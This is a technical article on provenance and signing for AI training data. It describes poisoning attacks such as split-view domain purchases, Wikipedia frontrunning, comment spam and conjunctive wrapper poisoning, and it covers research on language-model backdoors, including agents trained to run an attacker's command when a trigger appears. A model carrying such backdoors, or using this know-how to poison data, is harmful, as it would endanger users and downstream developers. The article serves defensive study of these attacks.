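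Dahme compared several controls against his attack on truck labels and a second attack that added a hidden trigger to the sound data. Monitoring overall accuracy revealed neither attack, and monitoring accuracy for each type of vehicle revealed only the changed labels. Signing the files at every stage would reveal both, but only if the attacker changes the data after it is signed. Dahme's threat model also includes a compromised labelling company, which could change the 48 labels before signing the file.

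An attacker who controls the machine running the filter can add documents before the machine hashes its output. The machine then signs a statement with the right digest but a false account of how the file was made. Cesarano and Monperrus make this argument about training clusters. They say SLSA and in-toto "relocate" the problem, because users must trust whoever issues the attestation. For a repeatable step such as filtering, in-toto can require two machines to produce the same output, which Nesbitt suggests as the defence against an attack like the one on SolarWinds. The two machines should not share an administrator or a software image, or one intruder could make both produce the same poisoned files.

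False provenance can be convincing. SLSA (2026) describes a recent software attack in which an attacker published 84 malicious packages under the name of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The attacker proposed a code change that ran inside the project's trusted repository and left malicious files in a shared cache. The project's release workflow later loaded those files, which stole its login token from memory and published the packages. The packages' provenance named the correct repository, workflow and code version. A user who compared only those fields with the expected values would have accepted the packages.

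A data pipeline that caches extracted text between jobs could have the same weakness. SLSA Level 3 forbids one job from influencing another this way, so a user also needs some reason to believe that the builder meets the level it claims.

### Attackers who can sign

A thief with the university's login can sign a poisoned corpus that passes the OMS check. But the corpus will lack provenance from the university's builder, so users who require both a signature and provenance will reject it. This protection fails if the thief has taken over the release workflow, as in the TanStack case.

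Dishonest insiders are harder to stop because they are entitled to sign. In 2024, a maintainer of xz, a widely used compression program, hid a backdoor in the release archive. The backdoor was not in the public source code, and Nesbitt argues that an in-toto rule requiring the archive's contents to match that code would have exposed it. An employee who packs the university's final shards could similarly add a few hundred documents to them. The shards contain numbers instead of text, so their digests can't match those of the text files. A checker would have to run the tokeniser on the deduplicated text and compare the result with the shards.

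If the same employee also runs deduplication and filtering, the poisoned documents can enter earlier and appear in every later statement. If a different person had to control each step, several people would have to cooperate in the attack. A company with a large data team can divide the steps this way more easily than a research group of three.

Metadata can be false even if the data is unchanged. If the university's bill of materials gives the filter's minimum score as 0.6 but staff used 0.2, a user can find the contradiction by comparing the bill with the builder's provenance. But this comparison can't reveal a false claim about something the builder never observed. If somebody gives the builder a folder of forum posts under the name "encyclopedia-2026-03", it will correctly record the name and the digest. A user could discover that the name is false only by comparing the files with those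 the encyclopedia publishes.

### Releases with unsigned files

Publishers sometimes sign the largest or most important files but not the small ones. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) examines what an attacker can do with the unsigned files. It covers finished AI applications rather than training data. Such an application usually includes a wrapper (code that prepares the user's prompt and formats the model's answer) and a settings file that the wrapper reads.

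In this attack, someone takes a legitimate model, changes the wrapper and the settings, and uploads the bundle again. The wrapper alters the model's answers only when it contains a hidden marker and the settings file contains a matching coded value. A scanner that reads one file at a time may therefore find nothing suspicious in either. For safety, the researchers made the alteration harmless, usually a visible banner above the answer.

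Arif and colleagues tried this with fifteen models. In the five tested most recently, the alteration appeared in 91% to 100% of answers without any defence and in 75% to 82% when Sigstore covered only the model and not the wrapper or settings. The signature did not cause this drop, because signing the weights has no effect on an unsigned wrapper. The hidden condition worked every time, and they attribute figures below 100% to the way programs displayed, read or filtered the answers.

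Arif and colleagues concede that signing the whole bundle, and checking it when the application runs, prevents the attack "by construction". So the weakness lies in what publishers choose to sign. The protection also depends on who signs. A user who expects the original developer's signature will reject the altered copy, but if the developer is the attacker, the complete bundle will have a valid signature. Arif and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own defence, which compares the wrapper with a trusted digest and can't help if the trusted version is malicious.

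A corpus also has small files, such as the script that loads its shards and the script's settings file. Suppose the university signed the shards but not these files. An attacker could change them so that the script replaced certain sentences as it passed text to the model. Every shard would still match the manifest, but the model would train on poisoned text. OMS avoids this by default because it signs every file in the folder. The risk returns when a team downloads the loading script from somewhere else.

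### Poison in the original pages

Someone who poisons a web page before the crawl doesn't need to defeat any signature. The attacker might edit the page shortly before the crawler visits, or buy the expired domain of a trusted site. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler method, posting comments on other people's websites.

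They estimated how many such comments would reach a training corpus, using about 182,000 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl collection. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted the comments into stored copies of the pages. The estimate multiplies three proportions:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of attempts to place a poisoned comment in the corpus through a random page would succeed. This estimate is the product of three shares: pages that have a comment section, inserted comments that remained after text extraction, and pages with those comments that then passed the filters of Dolma 3, an open training corpus. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would need to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The number of pages needed could be higher, because some sites block automated posts in ways that a stored page doesn't reveal.

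If the university's crawler collected one of these pages, every later check would pass, because the comment was on the page and the pipeline did process it as described. A carefully compiled corpus of public-domain books on an old website, with no signature or provenance record, would fail every check even though it could be harmless.

Provenance could still help a filter flag suspicious pages. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages that accept comments without a login, and comparing copies of a page from different crawls to find newly added text. Both methods require records about individual pages. The extraction step could also mark which sentences came from the comment section, information that most pipelines discard.

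### How few documents are enough

The figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, whose main experiment used 72 training runs. The attack worked about equally well at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest.

They found the same pattern in other settings. When they resumed the training of a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even though their share ranged from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned a finished chatbot to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

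Souly and colleagues left open whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and whether more complicated behaviour needs more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used clean data to turn each into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The poisoned documents were ordinary technical prose, such as notes on a software change, which mentioned that a trigger called for a particular command. That command would run a program of the attacker's choice.

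The backdoor survived all later training. When the trigger was a common type of file path, the largest agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. The figure was 51.9% for the mid-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, even the largest agent reached only 10.5%. The agents almost never issued the command without a trigger.

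These experiments used far more poison than Souly and colleagues did. The poisoned text made up 0.1% of the corpus, or about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests. That result comes from a single training run, and they did not test 250 documents. It is still unclear how many documents a complicated backdoor needs in a leading model, though the rise with model size is a bad sign.

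Graf and colleagues found a more reassuring trend with a different kind of attack, in which poisoned comments favoured one of two competing brands. At the highest poison rate, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured brand in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After further training as a chatbot, the rates were 54.0% and 51.3%, and larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones. The two attacks may differ because ordinary chatbot training often involves general opinions and so tends to overwrite them, but it would rarely include the attacker's trigger and so would not correct the model's response to it.

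### Why the dataset's record looks normal

A bill of materials describes the corpus as a whole, and 250 poisoned documents are too few to change its entries for language, source, licence and collection method. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, each poisoned document had about 1,680 tokens. At four characters a token, 250 of them take up about 1.7 megabytes, whereas the university's filtered corpus takes up 150 terabytes.

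Average quality scores are no more helpful. If a corpus has a billion documents with an average score of 0.8, 250 poisoned documents that score 0.6 would lower the average by only 0.00000005. An auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 0.25% chance of finding even one poisoned document.

Poisoning a corpus changes its digest, but this reveals the attack only if there is a digest of the clean version to compare against. When the poison arrives with the crawl, there is no such digest because the corpus never had a clean version.

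Filtering has to be very accurate to make up for this. In the gibberish experiment, the attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250. If an attacker plants 250, a filter that removes 60% of them leaves 100, and the attack would probably fail. If the attacker plants 2,500, the filter has to remove 96% to leave 100, and for 25,000 it has to remove 99.6%. Hu and colleagues' documents would be particularly hard to filter out because they read like normal technical writing.

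Testing the finished model may not reveal the problem either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks before the agent training, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how much worse a model predicts clean text as the share of corrupted training data rises. It reports that the damage depends on scale and on how far training has progressed, so it would be hard to set a fixed drop in quality that triggers an alarm. Because clean data can't be guaranteed, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run. They also recommend treating the corpus's provenance as part of the agent's security.

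### Tracing and recalling poisoned data

Provenance records can be useful even when they don't prevent an attack. If someone discovers the poisoned data later, good records can narrow the list of suspects and identify the models trained on it. They may also deter insiders, who know that the builder will record their account and settings, although nobody can count the attacks deterred this way. The university's records would do much less to deter an anonymous commenter.

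Suppose that in June, after the university has released its March corpus, a security researcher reports 250 poisoned pages on one website. The university could respond as follows.

1. It searches the crawl's index for the site's addresses and finds all 250 pages in three archives.
2. It follows the attestations from those archives to the filtered files. The filter rejected 110 of the pages and kept 140.
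3. It finds the 140 documents in 138 of the 100,000 final shards.
4. It publishes a signed notice with the digests of those shards.
5. Developers and auditors compare the digests with the training provenance of each model.

The third step requires a separate index that records each document's web address and final shard. The deduplication attestation lists every filtered file as an input, so with file-level statements alone, the university would have to treat all 100,000 shards as suspect. The index lets it narrow these to 138.

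The fifth step could have different results for different models. Model A's provenance lists the complete corpus, so A was trained on all 140 documents. Model B used a subset of the shards that includes none of the 138, so its developer can rule out this source of poison. Model C's developer never downloaded the corpus but fine-tuned model A, so C may have inherited a backdoor. Model D has no published provenance, so outsiders can't tell whether it is affected.

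To find model C, an investigator has to follow the links from dataset to model to descendant. Stokes and colleagues described provenance as a graph that people could trace in both directions, and software tools now do this for programs. Nesbitt gives the example of GUAC, which combines bills of materials and attestations into a searchable graph so a company can look up which of its products contain a newly discovered flaw.

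Even a perfect trace doesn't prove that model A has a backdoor. It was trained on 140 poisoned documents, and Souly and colleagues tested 100 and 250 but nothing in between, so the developer would have to test the model with the suspected trigger. The investigation is even harder if it starts from strange behaviour instead of a list of bad pages. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) explains that existing methods for tracing an output to its source often rely on records saved during training or on documents the model looked up when it answered. Code-completion models usually have neither. Provenance would limit the search to the documents the model was trained on, but there could still be a billion of them.

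The developer of model A could then retrain it without the bad documents, which would be expensive, or try to remove the backdoor. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) explores the second option. Researchers planted backdoors in several language models, then trained the models to ignore the known triggers, aiming to also remove triggers that the defender doesn't know.

The best evidence that provenance helps after an attack comes from software. In December 2024, attackers published four malicious releases of Ultralytics, a Python library for computer vision. According to *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) by PyPI, the main download site for Python packages, Sigstore's log and the attestations showed that the first malicious releases had come through the project's normal workflow. So investigators could focus on the source code and the build, and later found that the attackers had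 tampered with the build cache.

The attackers made the second round of releases with an old access token that the project had not cancelled. These releases stood out because they had no attestations and no matching activity in the code repository. *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, from deps.dev, a Google service that tracks open-source packages, also cites the incident as a case where attestations were useful. But they helped investigators more than users, because installation programs did not yet check for missing attestations. PyPI expected this type of attack to become less effective once they did.

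There seems to be no public case yet of signed provenance helping anyone trace poisoned training data. The closest comparison is a recall without such records. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images, and recommended that developers stop distributing models trained on it where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus note that no software connected the dataset to those models, so nobody could automate the recall or even list all the image generators trained on it.

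## Why do attestations break down for crawled web content?

An investigator can follow the university's attestations from a shard back to the crawl archives, where the earliest signature is the crawl operator's. The people who wrote the pages almost never signed them. The operator can attest that its crawler stored a certain text from a certain address on a certain day, but nobody else can confirm that the website sent that text.

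Getting the missing signatures would require the cooperation of millions of websites. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the crawl contains 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains, and that 479 million of the addresses were new. Much of the web consists of sites run by small businesses, parish councils and individual bloggers. Such sites tend to adopt new protocols years late, Common Crawl engineer Thom Vaughan remarks in *Notes from HTTP Workshop Basel and IETF 126 Vienna* (2026).

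### Why HTTPS leaves no proof for others

Most websites use HTTPS, which lets a crawler check that it has reached the right server. But a saved copy of the exchange can't prove to an auditor what the server sent. HTTPS authenticates the page with keys that both the server and the crawler hold, so the crawler could have forged the copy.

1. The crawler and the server exchange random values, from which both compute the same secret keys.
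2. The server sends its certificate and signs a record of these opening messages. The signature shows the crawler that it is talking to the certificate's owner.
3. The server sends the page in encrypted form, with a check value that it computes from one of the shared keys.

The signature in the second step doesn't cover the page, because the server hasn't sent it yet. Only the check value protects the page, and the crawler has the key that produces it, so the crawler could invent a page and compute a valid check value for it. The crawler's operator knows whether the page is real, but an auditor can't tell, even with a complete recording. HTTPS therefore lacks "non-repudiation", meaning proof that the sender can't later deny. *WACZ Signing and Verification* (Kreymer, Cushman and Summers) gives this as the reason existing web standards can't prove what a server sent.

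### Ways to strengthen the first link

Archivists, browser makers and cryptographers have developed several methods that could help.

| Method | What it can prove to an outsider | Cost | Use in large crawls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest in a WARC archive file | The page matches the digest stored with it | Almost nothing | Common |
| Signed WACZ archive | A certain archivist held these files at about a certain time | One signature and one timestamp per archive | None apparent |
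| Signed HTTP exchange | The website signed this page | A special certificate and new server software at every site | None apparent, and support is ending |
| HTTP message signature | The website signed this page's digest | A key and signing software at every site | None apparent for pages |
| TLS notary protocol | The website sent this page, unless the crawler and the notary colluded | Extra computing and network traffic for every page | None apparent |

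WARC is the standard file format for web crawls. Besides the page, a WARC file can hold the crawler's request and the server's headers. According to IIPC's *WARC 1.0*, it can also hold traffic from DNS, the system that matches domain names to servers. The contents list of ISO's *Information and documentation — WARC file format* (2017) marks four fields as mandatory: a record's identifier, length, date and type. The digest fields are optional.

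Because these digests are unsigned, they are useful mainly for finding damaged files and duplicate pages. Many crawlers also still use SHA-1, even though researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 digest in 2017. The examples in the WARC 1.1 specification use SHA-1 too.

A crawl operator could fix these problems with little work by signing a manifest of SHA-256 digests. The June crawl's pages fill 100,000 WARC files totaling 82.68 tebibytes (about 91 terabytes) compressed. That is slightly smaller than the university's corpus, so the hashing time and manifest size would be similar. The signature would protect the pages once the operator hashed them, but users would still have to trust the operator to be honest about what the websites sent.

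WACZ is a newer format that packs WARC files, their indexes and a manifest into one ZIP file. Kreymer and his co-editors specify two ways to sign the manifest. An anonymous signature comes with only a public key, so the user has to find out who owns the key. The other uses a certificate for the archivist's web domain and a timestamp from an independent service. The timestamp must fall within ten minutes of the stated creation time. Users can check one page without downloading the whole archive, since the index contains a digest for each record.

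The domain in the certificate belongs to the archivist, not to the archived website. As Kreymer and colleagues acknowledge, users must trust the archivist's software or an outside observer that signs the archive. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Web Archives* describes the technology as an "unbreakable digital chain of custody" for legal evidence, but the chain begins only when the archivist saves the page. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab has published a small signing library for WACZ, while the reference program's page on PyPI describes the signing feature as "alpha-quality". These tools suit a lawyer preserving a few pages, but nothing suggests that a billion-page crawl has used them.

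Signed HTTP exchanges came closest to supplying the missing publisher signature. The website signs the page together with its address, so anyone can pass on the signed copy and a browser will treat it as the site's own. Ueno (2019), in *Intent to Ship*, announced support in Chrome. A crawler could have stored the signed copies as evidence. But each signature lasts at most seven days, so the crawler would also have needed a timestamp to show that it collected the page before the signature expired.

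Few sites adopted Signed HTTP Exchanges (SXG). Neither Safari nor Firefox supported the format in 2024, according to the browser-feature tracker Can I use (*Signed HTTP Exchanges (SXG)*). The network company Cloudflare (2026) turned off its support in October 2025 and formally ended it in June 2026. The certificate authority Google Trust Services said it would stop issuing the special certificates because the standard was "not widely adopted" (*Signed HTTP Exchange issuance ending September 30, 2026*, 2026).

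Websites could now use a more general method, in which a server puts a page's digest in a header and signs that header. IETF's *Digest Fields* (2022), a draft standard, notes that an HTTP message signature over the header would protect the page as well. But current interest is mostly in signing the requests sent to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures with curl* (2026) announces experimental support for these signatures in curl, a popular download program, and describes them as protecting requests. Vaughan also reports that a standards group is working on signatures that crawlers can use to identify themselves to websites.

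A TLS notary protocol needs no cooperation from the website. The crawler and a second party, the notary, each hold part of the secret key for the connection, so the crawler can't compute a check value alone. The crawler has to commit to the encrypted page before it learns the notary's part, and the notary then signs the commitment. Because the two parties must perform the encryption jointly, the protocol takes far more computing and network traffic than an ordinary download. Assuming it added ten megabytes per page, the June crawl would have needed 21 petabytes of extra traffic, about 230 times the size of its compressed pages. Notarising a random sample would be more practical and might deter an operator from inventing pages on a large scale.

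Even if every website signed its pages, the signatures would not show who wrote the content or whether the domain had changed hands. A site's software would sign each page automatically, including any comments from strangers. Someone who bought an expired domain could also get a new certificate for it and start signing. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, obtained certificates for every domain they bought while studying how attackers could poison published datasets.

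### Images that change after the list is published

Carlini and colleagues' first attack exploits datasets published as lists of image URLs. Publishers often choose this format because storing the images would be expensive or raise copyright and privacy problems. The captions are fixed once the list is public, but the owner of each address can change the image at any time. The researchers call the attack "split-view" poisoning because the maintainer and a later user see different content at the same address.

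An attacker can easily change the content behind a dataset's URLs by buying expired domains. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets and found that $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% of the images in each. At July 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, cost no more than $60 a year. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of COYO-700M for under $1,000 on the day it came out, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it and some domains had expired in the meantime.

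The attack affects only people who download the images after the domain changes owners. To count these downloads, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and recorded the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. They counted a download only if one network address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and at least half of its requests were for those images. Over six months they logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

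They also tested whether changing images without changing captions would damage a model. For each of ten words, such as "apple", they chose 1,000 images whose captions contained the word and replaced them all with a single unrelated picture. They then trained an image-and-text model on LAION-400M with these changes, and it gave the attacker's label to six of the ten pictures. In a similar test, they made a safety filter flag nine of ten harmless pictures as obscene. Each target required changing only 0.00025% of the dataset.

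The researchers looked for signs that somebody had already done this and found none. But many of the images had changed for innocent reasons. Nine months after LAION-400M's release, about 183 million of its 408 million images were measurably different.

### What strict digest checks cost

The maintainer can defend against this attack by publishing a digest of each image with its address, so that the user's program can discard any image that doesn't match. This stops the attack if the maintainer computed the digest before the attacker took over the domain.

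To estimate how many images a digest check would reject, Carlini and colleagues used a copy of the Conceptual Captions dataset downloaded in 2018. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. Website owners routinely resize, crop or recompress their images, which changes the digest. A user who enforced the digests would therefore lose the other 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still available.

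A strict check would discard all 1.8 million changed images to stop a small attack. In the researchers' survey, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.08% of Conceptual Captions, or about 2,600 images. The check would therefore discard almost 700 probably harmless images for each one an attacker with that budget could poison. If nobody had attacked the dataset, the user would lose the 1.8 million images without preventing any harm. But ignoring 2,600 images would also be unwise, because 1,000 were enough for an attack on a dataset more than 100 times larger than Conceptual Captions.

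COYO-700M includes a perceptual hash for each image. A perceptual hash summarises how an image looks, so it usually stays the same, or nearly so, after resizing or recompression. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, because these functions are designed to tolerate small changes, not to resist deliberate matching. Carlini and colleagues conclude that switching to perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent the attack.

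Text has the same problem. The poisoned comments in Graf and colleagues' study averaged 37.5 words, so a comment of that length would add less than 4% to a 1,000-word page. A similarity test loose enough to accept ordinary edits would probably also accept the page with that comment added.

A better compromise might be to require a matching digest unless registration records show that the image's domain has had the same owner since the maintainer compiled the list. This would recover many changed but harmless images and block attackers who buy expired domains, though it wouldn't stop someone who broke into a website or persuaded its owner to cooperate.

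Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets and recommended SHA-256 digests. The table lists those ten, with LAION-5B's three parts counted separately, and three more that appeared after the study.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Digests of the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | Already had them, from version 1.2 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | Already had them |
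| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | None reported |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 1.04% | Added after the warning |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | Added after the warning, as an option |
| LAION-5B (three parts) | 2022 | 0.29% to 0.55% | Added after the warning |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | Perceptual hashes only |
| MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09% to 0.24% | None, although they came out after the study |

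Digests don't help if the download program doesn't check them. PubFig and FaceScrub have no official download program, and of the six most popular scripts for each, only one checked the digests. The situation is better for large datasets because most users rely on a single program, img2dataset. Carlini and colleagues added an option to check digests, but users have to turn it on.

The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference complained that the attack works only where standard protections are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that nearly every large dataset of the past decade lacked those protections. They also conceded that maintainers had a reason to omit digests. The makers of LAION-400M, they explained, had kept the check optional because "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

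A digest computed after the crawl also protects less than one computed during it. LAION (2024), the non-profit that compiled LAION-5B, computed its digests in early 2023, but the links came from crawls up to September 2022. If an image changed in between, its digest matches the changed version. LAION describes these digests as MD5 and SHA-1. The known weaknesses of both functions don't give an attacker a practical way to make a different file with the same digest as someone else's existing image, so they would mainly help an attacker who had planted the original image before LAION computed its digests.

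### Edits timed to a snapshot

A publisher can avoid the split view by storing the content and signing the stored copy. Everyone then trains on the same bytes, so an attacker gains nothing by buying a domain later. But the publisher has to choose when to copy each page, and Carlini and colleagues' second attack, which they call "frontrunning", exploits that timing.

Their example was Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time would rarely reach a training set. However, Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy its live pages and instead publishes regular snapshots, which dataset makers use. At the time of the study, it began copying the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying articles in order by ID number, and this took nearly a day.

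Because the programs ran at a steady speed, an attacker could predict when they would reach a given article:

time of the next copy ≈ start of this snapshot + (time of the article's last copy − start of the last snapshot)

For example, if the last snapshot began at midnight and reached an article at 9:40, and the next one begins at 2:00, the program should reach the article at about 11:40. Wikipedia doesn't publish when it copies each article, so Carlini and colleagues worked it out from the public edit history by checking which edits were in the previous snapshot. Most of their predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes.

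The attacker wants to edit the article shortly before it is copied, so that no editor notices the change in time. About 32% of the corrections in the researchers' data took more than an hour. The researchers used these times and the errors in their predictions of when articles would be copied to estimate that at least 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the English snapshot. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles would have to edit about 3,850.

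Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its bans on abusive accounts would probably lower the success rate. The researchers, who made no edits themselves, also chose the best timing with hindsight. But they assumed only one attempt per article, and a real attacker could try again after a correction. They repeated the estimate for 35 other languages, and 22 were easier to poison than English. The rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, mostly because smaller editions take less time to copy and so are easier to predict.

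A signature would make matters slightly worse. Suppose an attacker edits an article at 11:20, the snapshot program copies it at 11:40, and an editor corrects it at 11:55. The live page is clean again, but the signed snapshot contains the poisoned version. If a user removed the false text from a downloaded copy, the signature check would reject the corrected copy and accept the poisoned one.

Defences against vandalism have to be applied before a snapshot is signed. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. Because the average correction takes 2.5 hours, a malicious edit made at a random time would then have only about a 10% chance of reaching the snapshot. Wikipedia could also wait a day before finalising the snapshot and apply trusted editors' corrections from that period. In the researchers' data, editors made half of their corrections within five minutes and 90%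 within a day, so the share of vandalism that survived would fall from 50% to 10%. Provenance records could then include the waiting period, and users could refuse snapshots that lacked one. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

Wikipedia now makes up a much smaller part of training data. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT in 2018, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, according to Graf and colleagues, who put Common Crawl's share of Dolma 3 at 97%. Word and document shares aren't directly comparable, but protecting Wikipedia's snapshots clearly does little to protect the rest of such a corpus.

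Ordinary web pages are harder to protect because no one moderates the web as a whole. Waiting a day before collecting a page wouldn't help if nobody intends to remove a malicious comment from it. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a caption only if many sites pair it with the same image. A similar rule might backfire for text, because an attacker with automated posting tools can put the same claim on thousands of sites, while a true but obscure fact may appear on only one.

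### Pages that differ by visitor

A server can send different versions of the same page at the same moment, depending on the visitor's location, language, device or login. A signed snapshot records the version that one crawler received, and there may be no single original to compare it with.

An attacker can hide by sending different content to different visitors. In Carlini and colleagues' experiment, 77% of the traffic to the domains they bought had the same browser label, which is built into img2dataset and falsely identifies it as a 2020 version of Firefox. The owner of such a domain could send poisoned images to visitors with that label and the original images to everyone else, including a security researcher who opened the address in an ordinary browser.

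Crawlers that identify themselves are even easier to recognise. Common Crawl's crawler uses the name CCBot, and the signatures Vaughan describes would let a website verify a crawler's identity. These signatures should help site owners block impostors, but a malicious site could also use them to serve poisoned content only to the crawler it was targeting.

A crawler can reduce the uncertainty by storing its request with the reply and by attesting to its network address, location and software. An independent crawler could also visit some of the same pages under another name from another country, but the two digests would often differ for harmless reasons, such as a clock or a visitor counter on the page. Common Crawl also cuts files off after 5 mebibytes, so its digest of a longer file won't match that of a complete download. Comparing the extracted text would remove some of these differences,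 but someone would still have to decide which of the rest were suspicious.

### When content has to come out

A publisher may have to remove material from a dataset after signing it, because of a court order, a copyright complaint or the discovery of illegal images. LAION-5B is the best-documented case. LAION withdrew it on 19 December 2023, the day the Stanford Internet Observatory published its findings about illegal images in the dataset, and released a revised version of 5.5 billion entries, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024.

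The digests recommended as a defence against poisoning also helped with the clean-up. Two child-protection organisations gave LAION lists of 16.2 million digests of known illegal images and links, and the Stanford researcher David Thiel supplied more. LAION compared these with the digests it had computed in early 2023 and removed 2,236 matching links without opening any of them. LAION describes this figure as an upper limit on links to material known to those organisations, since many of the links were probably dead. The method can find only exact copies, because resizing an image changes its digest. This may be one reason why LAION also removed about 65 million entries based on an automated safety score and keywords.

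In software, users can usually compare two releases and see exactly what the maintainers removed. For LAION-5B, publishing such a precise record would have been dangerous because it would have worked as a directory of suspected abuse images. LAION therefore removed the illegal links together with tens of millions of harmless ones. Anyone with the old dataset can delete everything missing from the new one, but can't tell which links were illegal. An attestation for the new dataset could record that it is a subset of the old one and describe the filters, but it should not list the reason for each removal.

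A URL list is also easier to revise than an archive of pages. LAION stresses that its datasets contain only links, so it could remove an entry without touching any stored images. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025), who runs Common Crawl, explains that the organisation can't edit its published WARC files "without breaking their integrity". When a publisher asks it to remove material, it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. Skrenta was replying to an article in *The Atlantic* that accused Common Crawl of misleading publishers.

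The article's author, Alex Reisner, found that most of the crawls from 2013 to 2022 still contained *New York Times* articles, although the search tool reported "no captures" for the newspaper's site in every crawl from those years. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* reports that Reisner found incorrect search results for more than 1,000 other domains. Skrenta rejected the charge of deception and replied that the search tool was not designed to confirm removals. Common Crawl has also published a list of the legal opt-out requests it has received.

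Deletions don't have to break a signed archive if its publisher plans for them. If the archive used a Merkle tree with one leaf per page, the publisher could delete a page and keep only its leaf digest. The root would stay the same, so users could still verify every other page, and they could see from the bare digest that something was missing. The publisher should mix a random value into each leaf and delete that value along with the page. Otherwise someone could guess a short deleted text, such as a phone number, and confirm the guess by hashing it.

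This would protect only the publisher's own copy. Anyone who had already downloaded the page would still have it and could use the old leaf to prove that it was once in the archive. Publishers who want their articles out of training data would probably not be satisfied, but deleting the page while keeping the root intact is at least better than hiding it from search results.

### A public log of dataset entries

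Carlini and colleagues propose defences that assume the dataset's maintainer is honest and gives everyone the same list. For the longer term, they suggest relaxing this assumption with a transparency log of every entry's address, caption and digest. They model it on certificate transparency, the public logs in which certificate authorities record the certificates they issue for websites.

The log would make it hard for a maintainer, or an intruder in the maintainer's systems, to secretly give one user a poisoned list. The user's program would accept only entries that appear in the log, and anyone watching the log would see any unexpected entry. Website owners could search the log for their own domains, and researchers could use it to find expired addresses or wrong captions.

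If the only aim is to give everyone the same list, a much smaller log would be enough. The maintainer could sign each release and record the digest of its manifest, as publishers already do when they sign files with OMS and Sigstore. A dishonest maintainer could still log two different lists under the same version number, but both would be visible. Logging every entry is worthwhile mainly because outsiders can then search the contents. This only helps if someone does search them, and website owners have less reason to watch a dataset log than a certificate log, where an unexpected entry may mean that someone is impersonating their site.

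An append-only log also makes takedowns difficult. If LAION had logged every entry in full, the log would still contain the 2,236 links, as well as the nearly 400 links to pictures of children that Human Rights Watch asked LAION to remove for privacy reasons. Nobody could delete them without making the log fail its integrity checks. The maintainer could instead log only digests of the entries and keep the entries elsewhere, where it could delete them. Website owners would then have to search the maintainer's copy and trust that only legitimate removals were missing from it.

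## Can an outsider check that a model was trained on the attested data?

Signing and logging a corpus doesn't show which models were trained on it. Suppose the developer of model A signs its weights and publishes a signed bill of materials that names the university's March corpus. Both signatures would pass even if the developer had used a different corpus or added pirated books. SLSA provenance for the training run would link the digests of the corpus and the weights, but an outsider would have to trust the builder, and the developer of a large model may well run the builder itself.

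### Two different claims

The developer claims both that it used this data and that it used no other data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls these the precision and recall of a disclosure.

A checker can test the claim that the developer trained on the attested data because that data is known. For example, a model usually predicts a text better if it has trained on it. The claim that the developer used nothing else is harder to test because it covers every other text, and the checker doesn't know which ones to try. The model's own output is weak evidence either way. Shen and colleagues point out that a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, and can also complete, word for word, a passage that was not in its training data.

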